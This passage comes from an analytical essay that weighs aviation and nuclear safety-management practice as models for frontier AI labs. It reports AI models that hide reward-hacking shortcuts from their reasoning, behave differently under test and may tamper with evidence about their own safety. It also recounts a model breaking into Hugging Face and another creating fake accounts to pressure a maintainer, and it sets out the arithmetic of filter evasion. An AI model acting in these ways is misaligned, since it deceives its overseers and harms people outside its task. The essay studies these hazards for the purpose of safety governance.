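| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A lab that used mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning as its safety performance indicator would have reported a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions stayed about level in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

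People also behave differently when they are being assessed, and aviation has had to allow for this. A crew may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit, but flight recorders run on every flight. The closest equivalent at a lab is monitoring all of a model's real work as well as its tests. This helps, although a capable model could learn what the monitoring detects.

Bad test results also remain informative even when good ones are not. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. This is useful for hazard reporting, which starts from things that went wrong, but less useful to someone writing a safety case, who usually needs to show that nothing will go wrong.

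This difference weakens safety assurance the most, because the SMS loop depends on finding out whether a control works, and some of the evidence may come from the system that the control is meant to restrain. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that it can't guarantee the safety of a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. A lab can limit the problem by preferring controls and records that the model can't alter, such as the separate repository for the monitor's settings.

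### Labs discover abilities after training

An airline operates a design that the manufacturer has tested and the FAA has approved. Its staff know how high the aircraft can fly and how much runway it needs, and those limits don't change from month to month. A lab decides how to train a model and then tests it to learn what it can do. Anthropic says it can't yet give much advance detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

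*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes DO-178C, a standard used to certify aircraft software, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. An engineer can start with a requirement, such as sounding an alarm below a certain speed, and find the code that meets it. Nobody can do this for most of what a language model does, because its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers that were adjusted in training, not written by engineers to meet particular requirements.

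This is a serious problem for certifying models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, but it is less serious for an SMS. The FAA now requires manufacturers to have an SMS while they are still designing aircraft, so the system doesn't depend on a finished product. Much of a lab's safety also depends on the permissions, networks and monitors around the model, which engineers design and can describe. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Rismani and others, who found that hazard-finding methods from aviation and medical devices, including STPA, reveal hazards in machine learning but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

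A lab would still have to change the order in which it assesses risk. An airline can finish most of its risk assessment before it introduces a new aircraft. A lab's assessment before training is partly a forecast, so the lab should assess the model again when training ends, and once more after staff have used the model with its permissions restricted. Until then, the lab should assume that the model can do more than expected. OpenAI assumed the opposite about the model that broke into Hugging Face, and left it without the stronger monitoring.

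The first step of risk management is to describe the system. Uncertainty about a model's abilities makes that description less reliable for the model itself, but not for the rest of the system. The later steps become more important, because a lab will discover more of its hazards while the model is in use.

### Some people intend harm

Aviation separates safety from security. The international standards for an SMS are in Annex 19, while those for preventing hijacking and sabotage are in Annex 17. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration screens passengers and the FAA oversees airlines' safety management. A lab has to deal with criminals and terrorists who want to use its models, so much of its risk is a security risk, which an aviation SMS doesn't cover.

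Accidents and attacks call for different reasoning because an attacker looks for whatever the defender has missed. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If people made such requests by accident, one in 100 would get through. An attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Attackers also learn from each failure, so they may need fewer attempts. Anthropic says it expects to meet its standard for biological and chemical weapons continuously, but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

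Sharing safety information openly is also riskier for AI labs than for airports. An airport can safely tell every pilot about a confusing sign, but a lab that tells everyone about a way around its filters helps attackers. For this kind of risk, Kierans and colleagues look to cybersecurity, where developers monitor continuously and have a duty to repair flaws. Security researchers also practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the developer about a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before publishing it.

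An SMS would still catch many of the ordinary mistakes that attackers can exploit. Filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, so nobody had to evade them, and a routine check of coverage could have found the gap.

Labs also have a reason not to copy aviation's division between safety and security. When Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, it used an attacker's methods although no person had told it to attack anyone. The safety team might leave such an event to the security team, and the security team might treat it as a faulty test. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with an outage its agents caused in July. A lab would do better to put safety and security reports in one hazard log and restrict access to details that would help an attacker.

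An aviation SMS would not be sufficient for a lab because of misuse. Likelihood estimates based on past events poorly predict what a determined person will try next. Most of the system still applies to the safeguards against misuse, because someone has to be responsible for them, test them and notice when they are off.

### Rivals may not wait

When a lab's risk assessment calls for a delay, the lab may fall behind a competitor with lower standards. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The total risk from all developers is what matters to society. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely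 enough to prepare for.

Whether a careful lab makes the world less safe by pausing alone depends on how much risk its own models add and how much its presence at the frontier reduces the risk from everyone else, through its research, its example and its influence on the law. Suppose the lab adds 2 percentage points of risk and its rivals add 5. If the rivals would add 6 without it, pausing cuts the total from 7 to 6. If they would add 8, pausing raises the total from 7 to 8. Nobody has measured how much a lab's presence reduces the risk from its rivals, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate it.

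Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely accept the argument. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Pilots who expected punishment for reporting their own mistakes had a similar incentive to stay silent. On this view, a weaker promise could produce more honest risk assessments.

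The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened the exception to include cases where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep.

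Williams and Freund also worry that breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a Risk Report in which a company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will get less attention. Other companies might weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Williams and Freund say Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level, without risking its position. They argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. Its chief executive's later call for an FAA-style regulator partly meets that criticism.

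Airlines compete as well, but they share an interest in public trust, which makes it easier for them to pool safety data. Passengers bear the risk of a crash and can refuse to fly, and a crash at one airline can frighten customers of all the others. Chatbot users, by contrast, bear only a small part of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and most of the victims might never have been customers. A lab may also believe that reaching a powerful model first would give it a lasting advantage, which an airline wouldn't expect from opening a new route.

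Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies do depend on one another in this way, and increasingly know it. A dangerous release by one can push the others to follow, but a serious accident could also make the whole industry lose credibility and face legal consequences. The shared interest is probably real, but it is likely to be weakest before the first serious accident, when people still disagree about the danger.

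Competition weakens some parts of an SMS much more than others. A hazard log and a reporting channel cost little, and a lab gains from fixing a faulty test before it ruins a month's work. Monitoring adds more overhead, 20% in OpenAI's case, but the company adopted it anyway. Competitive pressure is greatest when a lab decides how much risk to accept. Several companies already measure their risk partly against their competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. If two labs took turns allowing themselves 10% more risk than the other, the accepted level would almost double in seven turns (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95).

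Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. This could raise standards, although Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. Its November decision to delay training by at least six weeks shows that a lab can sometimes slow down alone. A long delay that made the company lose its lead would be a much harder test.

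Aviation mostly avoids this problem by taking the decision away from the companies. An airline can't gain on its rivals by flying an uncertified aircraft. The 737 MAX shows that competition can still damage safety under such a system, but every manufacturer has to meet the same minimum standard. When AI labs race, most of a voluntary SMS remains usable, but its power to stop work becomes unreliable, and only a rule that binds all the labs would fix that.

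### Where nuclear practice would help more

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because an accident could do more damage than the industry could pay for. They compare AI with power stations and meltdowns, and set aside the nuclear arms race, which critics have called a poor model for AI. Nuclear practice looks most useful for three of the gaps in the aviation model: irreversible harm, misuse and competition.

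The nuclear industry has long experience of planning for disasters that cause irreversible harm, where a company can't rely on learning from the accident afterward. Kierans and colleagues argue that discussion of who would be liable, and for how much, has to begin when a risk becomes visible, not after the harm. They want developers to document how they weighed serious risks and why they decided to go ahead. A lab could add this documentation to its hazard log for any decision that the accountable executive has to make.

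Nuclear law also connects safety with security more closely than an aviation SMS does. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm that other people cause if its security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI lab would be liable for an attack by someone who stole a poorly protected model, which would give the lab's executives a financial reason to care about safeguards against misuse.

Liability could also reduce the pressure to race, provided it applied to every lab. Research by Decker and Rauhut, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern themselves, as well as on whether they meet regulations. A good record can make it easier to get insurance and finance. If lenders treated AI companies the same way, one with a poor safety record might pay more to borrow, which would offset some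 of what it gained by moving fast.

Since 1957, the American Price-Anderson Act has capped liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the system has an obvious weakness in that the cap does nothing to limit the damage itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. A cap gives a company less financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, so the certification would have to be strict enough to make up for it.

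Nuclear companies can also follow procedures without acknowledging the danger. Juraku and Sugawara, whom Kierans and colleagues cite, found that Japan's nuclear system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist beneath formal compliance. Much the same failure occurred at Lac-Mégantic, so copying nuclear power instead of aviation would not protect a lab from it. Nor would it help much with a model that behaves differently under test, because nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with a reactor that could detect an inspection.
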